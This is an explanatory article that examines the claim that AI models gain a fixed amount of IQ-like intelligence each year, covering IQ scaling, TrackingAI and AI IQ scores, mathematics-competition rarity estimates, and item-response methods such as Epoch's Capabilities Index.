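# Does AI intelligence rise by a steady amount each year? IQ-like scores, trends and their critics

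## The claim that AI gains a fixed amount of intelligence each year

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have become far more capable within a few years. One claim is that they gain the same amount of intelligence every year. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made a version of this claim in February 2025. He said AI models gain roughly one standard deviation of IQ each year, which is 15 points on the usual scale, though he called this a feeling rather than a measurement.

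Altman was talking with Masayoshi Son, who heads the Japanese investment company SoftBank Group, at an event in Tokyo on 3 February (SoftBank, 2025). OpenAI and SoftBank were announcing a joint venture to sell AI to large Japanese firms. Son said the executives in the audience came from companies that together accounted for about half of Japan's GDP. It would be unfair to hold an offhand remark at a commercial event to the standard of a research finding.

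The underlying idea is common, though, and appears elsewhere with fewer caveats. Altman himself wrote of "linearly increasing intelligence" in *Three Observations* (2025), an essay on the economics of AI. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI proposed using a number of this kind in rules that limit how smart AI may become relative to people. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

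### How IQ scores work

An IQ score begins as a raw score, the number of questions a person gets right. That number means little until there is something to compare it with, so the makers of the test first give it to a large sample of people of various ages. A later test-taker's raw score then has a rank: it beats some share of the people of the same age in the sample. The last step turns this share into a number by way of the bell curve, the shape that statisticians call the normal distribution. The formula is

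IQ = 100 + 15 × z

where z is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of people below it. Someone who beats exactly half the sample has a z of 0 and an IQ of 100. Someone who beats 84% has a z of 1 and an IQ of 115, and beating 97.7% gives 130. The standard deviation (SD) is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. It comes to 15 points because psychologists chose 15, just as they chose 100 for the average.

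On an imaginary test of 60 questions, 40 right answers might beat half the sample, 46 might beat 84% and 49 might beat 97.7%. The corresponding IQ scores are 100, 115 and 130. Going from 100 to 115 takes six more right answers, but going from 115 to 130 takes only three. An IQ score is a person's rank in the sample, converted to fit a bell curve whatever the shape of the raw scores. IQ points therefore do not measure an amount of intelligence the way kilograms measure mass. Psychologists conceded something like this early on. In 1923 Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test". *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Notes from the Circus, 2026) revives the line against the AI companies.

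Because the score is a rank, the conversion also works in reverse. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* proposes estimating how rare a person must be to match the machine, then reading the equivalent IQ off the curve. Mathematics suits this method because competitions publish their results and we know how many people are born in the United States each year, about 4.1 million. If only 100 people born in a given year ever reached a certain level, that level would correspond to one person in 41,000, or an IQ of about 161.

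Rarity also helps show how large a gain Altman's remark implies. The table shows an imaginary series of models that starts at the human average and gains one SD a year. The rarities for scores up to 145 are those in *What AI scores*, and the rest follow from the same curve.

| Years from the start | IQ | People who score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 115 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 130 | 1 in 40 |
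| 3 | 145 | 1 in 750 |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion |

After six years, about eight living people would still be ahead of the model. A year later, the curve implies that only one person in about 780 billion would be, so there would be nobody left to rank the model against. In practice, the scale stops being usable much sooner. A sample of 2,000 people would contain about three with an IQ above 145 and probably none above 160, so test makers would have no one to calibrate higher scores on. If the remark is literally about IQ, it can therefore hold for only a few years. Claiming that AI gains a fixed amount of intelligence each year for longer than that requires another scale.

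### Moore's law and the straight line

Moore's law is the obvious precedent for steady technical progress. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would double every 12 months and reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's entry for 1965. The average processor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*. That works out to one doubling every 2.03 years, close to his revised forecast. On an ordinary chart, such growth looks flat for decades and then almost vertical. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same space, the same figures lie close to a straight line.

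A straight line on a logarithmic axis means constant percentage growth, here about 41% a year, while on an ordinary axis it means a gain of the same number of units each year. A value that starts at 100 reaches 250 after ten years if it gains 15 points a year, and 405 if it grows 15% a year.

Percentage growth makes sense for transistors because zero means no transistors, but IQ has no such zero. The average IQ is set at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a gain of one standard deviation from the average is 15%. If psychologists had chosen 500 and 100 instead, the same gain would be 20%. A percentage gain in IQ therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, so Altman's remark has to mean a constant number of points.

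A fixed yearly gain in points and the exponential growth of Moore's law can still describe the same process. When a quantity grows by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm grows by a constant amount. In *Three Observations*, Altman describes a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If that is right and those resources grow exponentially, intelligence would rise by a fixed number of points a year.

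Altman uses Moore's law in that essay to discuss prices. He writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, compared with a doubling every 18 months under Moore's law. TechRadar pointed out that Moore's figure was two years, which referred to the number of transistors on a chip. The 18-month figure came from Moore's colleague David House, who was predicting chip performance. The error is small, but it is relevant to the analogy because even for chips, two sensible measures of progress had different rates.

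### The tools for measuring models

Researchers have found no unit of intelligence that they can count the way they count transistors on a chip, so they compare AI models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems marked right or wrong.

Sooner or later, the best models score so close to a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. If one model gets 97% and another 98%, the second may be slightly or enormously better, and the test has no questions left that could show which. Saturation also limits how long a trend on one benchmark can last, since a score that rises 15 percentage points a year from zero reaches 100% within seven years. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index,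 a yearly survey of the field, that AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever. To follow progress over many years, researchers have to combine the results of different tests, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

They also have to decide which models to follow. Companies release small, cheap models all the time, and an average over everything on sale would mostly track what customers will pay for. Most trends therefore cover frontier models, those at or near the best available when they come out. One change of method among frontier models was the reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem in a long written chain before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. A new method like this could make scores jump, or make them climb faster from then on, and a single straight line through the years before and after would hide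 either change.

### Four claims in one

The statement that AI gains a fixed amount of intelligence each year contains four separate claims.

1. *One number.* A single score is enough to tell, to a good approximation, how well a model does across the whole range of mental tasks.
2. *Equal units.* One point stands for the same amount of improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top.
3. *Linear rise.* The score of the best models has gone up by about the same number of points each year.
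4. *Continuation.* It will go on doing so.

The first two claims raise little difficulty for transistors, because they can be counted and each is an equal unit. Arguments about Moore's law have concerned its pace and how long it can last. For intelligence, all four claims are unsettled, and any one of them could be false even if the other three were true.

Suppose that models have just two skills, solving mathematical problems and working out what a user wants, and that both can be measured perfectly. If skill at mathematics rises by two units a year and the other skill stays the same, their average rises by exactly one unit every year, although neither skill does. Real models may improve unevenly too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the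 user wanted it to do. This is one reviewer's judgement, though Mowshowitz adds that most of the feedback from other users was also negative.

An IQ score is also an average of this kind. IEEE Spectrum, in *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, calls it a summary statistic over partly related tasks, including memory, logic, mathematics and vocabulary. The score is useful for measuring people because someone who does well on one of these tasks tends to do well on the others, but models need not follow this pattern. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes further. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that any way of reducing this to a single linear quantity is arbitrary. In the two-skill example, the yearly gain depends on how the skills are weighted.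 If mathematics counts for three quarters of the average instead of half, the gain becomes one and a half units, even though the models have not changed.

Suppose that a single number is enough and ranks every model correctly, but that equal steps on its scale are not equal amounts of intelligence. If the best models score 10, 20 and 30 in successive years, squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900. The ranking is the same, but the steady rise has become an accelerating one. Unless there is a reason to prefer the first scale, the steady rise in scores is little evidence that intelligence itself rises steadily. Notes from the Circus argues against Altman that "linearly increasing intelligence" means something only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts. Altman's further claim that the economic value of such an increase is "super-exponential" has the same problem, because on a suitably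 stretched scale the same value would rise in proportion to intelligence.

Even a perfect scale might show an uneven rise, say 5 points one year and 25 the next. Anyone who looked only at the first and last scores would find an average of 15 a year and might mistake it for a fixed yearly gain. Altman no longer describes progress as even. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that he told an Amazon conference in December 2026 that progress had accelerated sharply that year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027. With exponential growth, a mistake about the pace leads to large errors. If transistor counts had doubled every year from 1971 to 2021, the rate in Moore's first forecast, the processors of 2021 would have had about 45 million times as many transistors as they did.

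Finally, even if progress has been steady so far, it could slow if money, electricity or chips run short. Amodei writes that continuation is "not certain" and bases his confidence on a decade-long track record. Moore's law is a precedent for a long-lasting trend, but *What is Moore's Law?* (Our World in Data, 2023) stresses that it is an observation about a trend and not a law of nature. In notes on Amodei's essay, Glenn Lockwood remarks that people have reinterpreted Moore's law so that it would continue to hold, and that they are now doing the same with AI's scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources behind it. If Lockwood is right, a forecast of steady progress can be tested only when the forecaster fixes the measure beforehand.

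The properties an intelligence score needs depend on how it is used. A rule that forbids training models above a certain score needs a single number that ranks models correctly, but it doesn't need equal units, because it only separates models above the limit from those below. An investor who wants to know what year models will reach a given score needs the score to rise predictably, but doesn't need equal units either. Equal units are necessary for claims that progress is speeding up, slowing down or holding steady.

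## IQ tests given to AI systems

The most literal way to check Altman's remark is to give AI models an IQ test and track the scores over time. Researchers gave IQ tests to computer programs long before ChatGPT, and the early results made some of them doubt the method.

### Early machine scores

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests. It searched each question for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify its type, then applied a rule for that type. Given 3, 6, 12, 24, it would check whether the numbers rose by a fixed amount, then whether each was a fixed multiple of the last, and answer 48. The program couldn't process images, so for a picture question with n possible answers it received 1/n of a point, the average result of guessing. Sanghi and Dowe also had to retype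 most of the questions in a form it could read.

The program's scores varied widely around the average, a spread rarely seen in people's scores. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only 59 and 60 on two others.

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged IBM to let its program Watson, which had just won the quiz show Jeopardy!, take a set of new intelligence tests written by psychologists. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a program from 2003 had in effect already met part of the challenge, and that its success was evidence against the tests. The program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work, and nobody thought it was intelligent. Psychologists could write tests it would fail, but programmers would then extend the program and the psychologists would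 have to write harder tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared such tests to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors, because a CAPTCHA separates people from current software without measuring the intelligence of either.

Hernández-Orallo had already tried to build a better test. It also used sequence puzzles, but he set the difficulty of each one by the length of the shortest program that could generate the sequence. People who did well on it also tended to do well on IQ tests. The 960-line program scored slightly better than people on this test too.

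In *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Shi and Liu (2017) rated search engines and voice assistants on 15 subtests covering four abilities: taking in information, giving it out, storing knowledge and creating it. They called the score an IQ but calculated it as a weighted average of the four abilities, which is not how IQ is usually scored. Google's search engine rose from 26.5 in 2014 to 47.28 in 2016, when Apple's assistant Siri scored 23.94. Eighteen-year-olds scored 97 and six-year-olds 55.5.

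The average six-year-old scores 100 on a real IQ test because six-year-olds are compared with each other, so Google's score of 47 was not an IQ of 47. Google gained about ten points a year and its Chinese competitor Baidu about five, but different weights would have changed these gains.

### The TrackingAI record

Many of the IQ scores in recent news reports come from TrackingAI, a website run by the television producer Maxim Lott. He set it up to track chatbots' political leanings and later added IQ tests. Lott's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes two of them, a public test by Mensa Norway and an Offline Test whose questions he does not publish.

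Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 puzzles and a time limit of 25 minutes. Each puzzle shows a grid of nine boxes, one of them empty, and the test-taker picks the missing shape from six options. Every puzzle counts the same, and wrong answers are not penalized. Scores range from 85 to 145, so the test cannot measure a higher IQ.

Models did badly at first, partly because they misread the pictures. So in March 2024 Lott described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could have drawn it. Lott's post *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, which gave it an IQ score of 85. Anthropic's newly released Claude 3 was the first model to score above 100.

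GPT-4 solved 13 of the 35 puzzles, for a score of 85. For models that did worse, Lott extended the scale downwards by three points per puzzle, the rate near the bottom of the official range. Random guessing gets one puzzle in six right, or about 5.8 of the 35. That is about 7.2 fewer than GPT-4, so a program that picks letters at random scores about 21.5 points lower, an "IQ" of roughly 63.5.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly in September 2024, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. According to the headline, it outscored nine in ten people, which corresponds to an IQ of about 120. The table's April 2025 scores come from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, and the GPT-5.2 Pro score comes from Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI*.

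| Date | Model | Public test | Offline Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4, questions in words | 85 | |
| September 2024 | o1 | about 120 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o | 95 | 64 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 |
| April 2025 | o1 Pro, questions in words | 122 | 107 |
| April 2025 | o1 Pro, questions as images | 86 | 97 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | |
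| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 145 or 150 | |

The last row has two figures because the reports give different scores. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* gives 150 but doesn't specify whether the model received words or images. Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) gives 145 for the version that received images, the same score as xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode. The two outlets also differ by a point on o3. TrackingAI reports the average of a model's seven latest attempts, so small differences can arise when outlets check the scores on different days.

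A score of 150 is stranger, since the test stops at 145. Lott may have extended the scale upwards in the same way as downwards, though this is a guess. At three points per puzzle, 35 right answers would come to 151, so 150 would mean an almost perfect paper and 145 would mean two mistakes. *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests* points out that on tests for people, too, the difference between 145 and 150 may come down to one or two questions. The scores of 145, 147 and 150 are best read as all at or near the top of the test.

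The best score on the public test rose from just over 100 in March 2024 to at least 145 in spring 2026, which is more than 20 points a year and faster than the 15 Altman described. The rise was uneven, with gains of nearly 20 points in the first six months, about 16 in the next seven, and between 9 and 14 in the year after that. The last gain looks close to Altman's figure, but o3 had already scored 136, only nine points below the official maximum of 145. A large improvement that year and a modest one could therefore both have produced a score of 145.

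Professional tests have the same limit. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, a psychologist describes giving ChatGPT parts of a standard verbal IQ test. It got the maximum score on the subtests of general knowledge and of similarities between concepts.

### Leaked questions and missing pictures

The Mensa Norway test is publicly available online, so its puzzles and discussions of the answers may well be in the text that companies use to train their models. Lott uses the Offline Test to address this objection. On that test, o1 kept its lead over the other models, so remembered answers cannot fully explain the lead.

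In April 2025 o3 scored 20 points lower on the private Offline Test than on the public one, a difference larger than a year's gain at Altman's rate. GPT-4o scored 31 points lower, which put it at about the level that guessing would reach on the public test. Leaked questions could explain these gaps, but so could a harder private test, which is how CryptoSlate's later article describes it. CryptoSlate also complained in 2025 that TrackingAI had not explained how it converts right answers into IQ points. Unless the two tests share a scale, the difference between a model's scores does not measure how much it had memorised.

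o1 Pro scored 15 points lower on the Offline Test than on the public test when it received the questions in words, but 11 points higher when it received them as images. If the Offline Test were simply harder, both scores should have been lower. Models may have seen something close to the wording of the public puzzles, or the images in the Offline Test may be clearer. The differences may also be due to chance, which is hard to assess because TrackingAI published no margins of error.

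Even when the questions are kept secret, a model may have practised on thousands of similar grid puzzles in training. CryptoSlate reports that TrackingAI acknowledges this possibility. People can practise too, but test makers calibrate the scale on people who mostly haven't.

Another objection is that describing the puzzles in words can make them easier. People have to notice which features of a picture matter, but a careful description has already picked them out. Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 that defining a picture symbolically might help the program too much. The format can have a large effect on scores. o1 Pro scored 122 on the public test with words and 86 with images, a difference of more than two standard deviations.

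This objection is now much weaker for Lott's test. In Voronoi's figures for 2025, the image version of GPT-4o scored 63, no better than guessing. A year later, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 with images. That score can't be due to someone else's description of the puzzles, although the test's ceiling prevents a comparison with the best text scores.

The scores of GPT-4-generation models can also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, reports that Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 models a set of IQ tests from 1996. The best models scored about 125 on the text questions and 103 on the visual ones. No model found more than 20% of the missing numbers in number puzzles, although the program from 2003 was good at number series. The score of Microsoft's Bing Chat also varied between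 its creative, precise and balanced modes, which differed only in the hidden instructions given to the same model.

Mensa Norway offers its public test as an indication of ability and warns that it is no substitute for a professional test. Mensa International describes its *Mensa IQ Challenge*, which borrows the Norwegian test, as "for entertainment purposes only".

### Converting benchmark results into IQ

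In May 2026 the entrepreneur Ryan Shea took a different approach with a website called AI IQ. The site converts models' results on twelve existing benchmarks into IQ-like scores, rather than giving the models an IQ test. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) describes the three steps of the conversion.

1. The site groups the benchmarks into four kinds of reasoning: abstract, mathematical, programming and academic. The abstract group, for example, consists of two sets of visual pattern puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.
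2. A curve for each benchmark turns the model's result into an IQ. Shea calibrated these curves by hand, with lower maximums for benchmarks that are easy or whose answers may have leaked.
3. The site combines the results into a score for each group, and the model's IQ is the plain average of the four:

IQ = ¼ (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic)

A model needs results in at least two groups to get a score, and missing results lower the score. This stops companies from gaining by leaving out bad results, but it could also understate the ability of new models that few people have tested.

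In mid-May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest score, about 136. GPT-4 Turbo had scored near 75 in October 2023, so the leading score had risen by about 60 points in 30 months, or 24 a year. This rate, a little more than one and a half standard deviations a year, is again faster than Altman's figure.

The weak point is the second step, converting results into IQ points. Psychologists base this conversion on the scores of a sample of people. Nobody has given FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems in Shea's mathematical group, to a representative sample of adults, almost all of whom would score zero. Shea therefore had to decide how many IQ points to assign to a given result. Suppose that models solve 20%, 40% and 60% of a benchmark in three successive years. Converting these results to 100, 115 and 130 shows steady progress, while converting them to 100, 120 and 130 shows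 a slowdown, and no human data can settle which conversion is right.

Critics on social media also objected that Shea had not published the exact curves. VentureBeat agreed that the raw data and precise formulas were missing, though Shea's site lists the benchmarks and shows the shape of each curve. The site calls human IQ a metaphor, according to *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*.

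The two websites can give the same model quite different scores. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an IQ of about 131 on AI IQ and 141 on TrackingAI. A gap is expected because AI IQ averages results from mathematics, programming, academic questions and puzzles, while TrackingAI uses only puzzles. An IQ of 140 therefore means little unless its source is known.

### Mathematical rarity

*What AI scores* estimates a machine's IQ from the rarity of the people who can match it, using real counts of people instead of hand-made curves. It applies this method to mathematics competitions in the United States. The steps run from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for which students have to qualify, to a perfect paper at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

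| Level | Americans per year | Rarity | "Math-IQ" | First AI to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME qualifier | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| IMO team member | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof (2024) |
| IMO gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| IMO perfect score | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Celia and dots-note 3.0 (2026) |

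The calculation for the last row uses the 4.1 million people born in the United States each year. On average, one American gets a perfect score every two years, so the rarity is one in 8.2 million. On a standard bell curve, that share of people lies above z = 5.16, which corresponds to an IQ of 100 + 15 × 5.16, or 177. The two systems in that row, from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 42 out of 42 in July 2026 under the same official grading as the human contestants.

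Many people with the necessary talent never enter a competition, but this far out on the curve, even a tenfold error in the count changes the score by only about six points. If ten times as many Americans could have produced a perfect paper with the right training, the rarity would fall to one in 820,000 and the score from 177 to 171.

The choice of levels is a bigger problem. The figure of 170 for an Olympiad team member partly reflects the contest's limit of six contestants per country, since a country's seventh-best student might be almost as good. The pace of progress also depends heavily on the starting point. From AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built for mathematical proofs, to the first perfect papers, the gain was seven points in two years, a pace far below Altman's figure. From o1, a general-purpose model, it was 33 points in under two years, or about 18 a year, which is slightly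 above his figure.

The score also covers only mathematics, as the name "Math-IQ" indicates. The same method would give a pocket calculator an unlimited multiplication-IQ, because it multiplies faster than anyone alive.

Even within mathematics, the method works only while some people can still match the machine, and if IQ scores rose steadily, soon nobody could. If o3's score of 136 in April 2025 had been a true IQ and the best models gained 15 points every year, they would reach 181 in April 2028, when some 270 people in the world would still be ahead. In April 2029 they would reach 196, a level expected in one person in 13 billion on the IQ curve.

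In mathematics, AI may already have reached the point where its results can't be matched to an IQ. *What AI scores* mentions a disproof of the general Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, among several recent AI results that are plausibly superhuman. No person had achieved any of these results before AI did, and an IQ can't be calculated from the bell curve for a rarity of zero.

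### A score built on human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A model that does so on everything scores 100%, and it gets no extra credit for exceeding that level.

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts the results of many mental tests into broad abilities such as reasoning and memory. The blogger Cremieux, in *Nonhuman Intelligence*, calls it the dominant model in intelligence testing. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten abilities and weight them equally. GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57%. The average gain was about 12 percentage points a year, but two scores are too few to tell whether it was steady.

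These points are not IQ points, and each ability can add only a limited number of them. Once a model has the full 10% for mathematics, even a proof that mathematicians have sought for a century would not raise its score. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and a model with a zero there cannot exceed 90% in total, however quickly it improves elsewhere. A slowdown in this score might therefore mean only that the remaining abilities are the hardest to develop.

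### Tests validated only on people

The objections about leaks and ceilings concern particular tests, and better tests could meet them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo raised the more basic objection that IQ tests rely on a population of people who are broadly alike, and no such population of machines exists. Test makers call a question hard when few people get it right. But a programmer can build a machine that solves the hard questions and fails the easy ones, in which case its number of right answers doesn't measure its level.

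They applied the same argument to the general factor, or g, the single statistical dimension that best summarises how people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Simple programs can complete a series, a task closely related to g in people, but the machines of 2012 could not read distorted letters, which probably has little to do with g. A test that measures general ability in people may therefore measure something much narrower in a machine.

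Cremieux tested whether scores from Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the Claude 3 models, had the same statistical structure as those of people who had taken the test in an earlier study. The model answered 26 grid puzzles, described in words, fifty times, but its answers were nearly the same every time and left too little variation for this analysis. Cremieux could still compare which puzzles were hard. Groups of people with different amounts of training tended to find the same puzzles hard, but the puzzles that were hard for Claude bore no relation to theirs. The written descriptions did not explain this difference, since 36 volunteers who got the same questions as Claude resembled the other people and not Claude.

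This is one experiment on a model from early 2024, with volunteers recruited online. It would be difficult to repeat on the best models of 2026 with puzzles as easy as Mensa Norway's, because a model that solves nearly all of them makes too few mistakes to compare with the pattern of people's mistakes.

Cremieux argues that how a model gets its answers matters even when they are right, citing research by Filip Lievens and colleagues on medical school admission tests. Applicants' scores on their first attempt correlated with intelligence and predicted their later grades, but their scores on a retake were more closely related to memory and no longer predicted grades. The same score can therefore support different predictions depending on what produced it. An employer can reasonably expect a person with an IQ of 145 to learn an unfamiliar job quickly, but would need separate evidence to expect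 this of a model with the same score.

Defenders of the tests can point to results on other benchmarks. CryptoSlate notes that GPT-5.4 also set a record on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and did better than people on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use. When scores on several unrelated tests rise together, a lucky set of puzzles is unlikely to be the cause. That is a good reason to keep using grid puzzles as one benchmark among many, but the results don't need to be converted into IQ, since the number of puzzles solved ranks the models just as well.

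## Combining many benchmarks into one score

Grid puzzles test one narrow skill. Combining results from many benchmarks covers more skills, but a plain average is unreliable because researchers rarely test early and late models on the same benchmarks. They lose interest in a test once the best models score near the maximum, and harder replacements arrive after most of the early models have gone out of use. If an early model averages 80% on three easy tests and a far better one averages 40% on three hard tests, the average ranks the weaker model first.

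A single benchmark isn't enough, because even before it saturates, it can't distinguish between models that are too weak for it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better.

### Item response theory

Examiners face a similar problem when they compare students who sat different exams. A student who scores 70% on a hard exam may be better than one who scores 80% on an easy exam, but the examiners have to work out how much harder the first exam was. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the students' ability and the exams' difficulty together from the marks. This is possible because some students sat both exams, and if they did worse on one, it was probably the harder exam. Similarly, chess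 puzzles can be rated on the same scale as players.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

- *Capability* is the model's position on the scale, which for the finished index is its ECI score.
- *Difficulty* is the benchmark's position on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
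- *Slope* is how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty.
- *σ* is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). It turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. For example, σ(−2) is 0.12, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(2) is 0.88.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both, so the formula gives it a score of σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37) = 59% on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97) = 72% on ARC-AGI. The middle three rows of the table are Epoch's, and the first and last follow from the formula.

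| ECI of the model | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |

Between ECI scores of 140 and 150, ARC-AGI is the better test, because the expected score rises by 47 percentage points, against 20 on WeirdML. Above 165, ARC-AGI is nearly useless, because a further five ECI points would add about one percentage point, against five on WeirdML. Raising the benchmark score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. According to Ho and colleagues, scores rise steeply with ECI when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, and more gradually when they range from easy to very hard.

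The same formula can compare models that have no benchmark in common. In an imaginary example with three models and two benchmarks, both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. On the older benchmark, the first model scores 50% and the second 90%. On the newer one, the second model scores 10% and the third 50%. A score of 90% puts a model 22 points above a benchmark's difficulty, because σ(0.1 × 22) is 0.9, and a score of 10% puts it 22 points below. The second model is therefore 22 points above the first and 22 below the third, so the third is 44 points above the first. If the newer benchmark had a slope of 0.2, the gap between the second and third models would shrink to 11 points and the total gap to 33. A comparison across several years therefore depends on accurate slopes for the benchmarks that link the models.

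### The Rosetta Stone paper

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, or about seven per model, covering roughly a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks because such a model provides little basis for comparing benchmarks.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models can't score highly on it. These definitions depend on each other, but a computer can search for all the unknowns at once, as with simultaneous equations. There were 255 unknowns: a capability for each of the 179 models, plus a difficulty and a slope for each of the 38 benchmarks.

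Ho and colleagues used least squares, a standard way of fitting a formula to data. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It calculated the expected score for each of the 1,324 results, squared the difference from the actual score and added up the squares. Then it adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes step by step to minimize this total plus a small penalty for extreme values. The calculation uses no release dates or information about training, so it doesn't assume that capabilities rise in a straight line over time.

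However many scores there are, they can't determine all 255 numbers. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, and so leaves every expected score unchanged. The size of a unit is just as free. If all capabilities and difficulties become ten times as large and all slopes ten times as small, the two changes cancel:

slope × (capability − difficulty) = (slope ÷ 10) × (10 × capability − 10 × difficulty)

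The researchers therefore have to choose a zero point and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which left 253 numbers to estimate. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

The formula's predictions had an R² of 0.86 over all the scores, meaning that they accounted for 86% of the variation, and the typical error was about ten percentage points. Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve, since anyone can predict that models will do better on WinoGrande than on FrontierMath. Within a single benchmark, where the formula has to predict which models do better than others, the average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the S-curve. The largest misses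 reflected models' particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability implied, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images.

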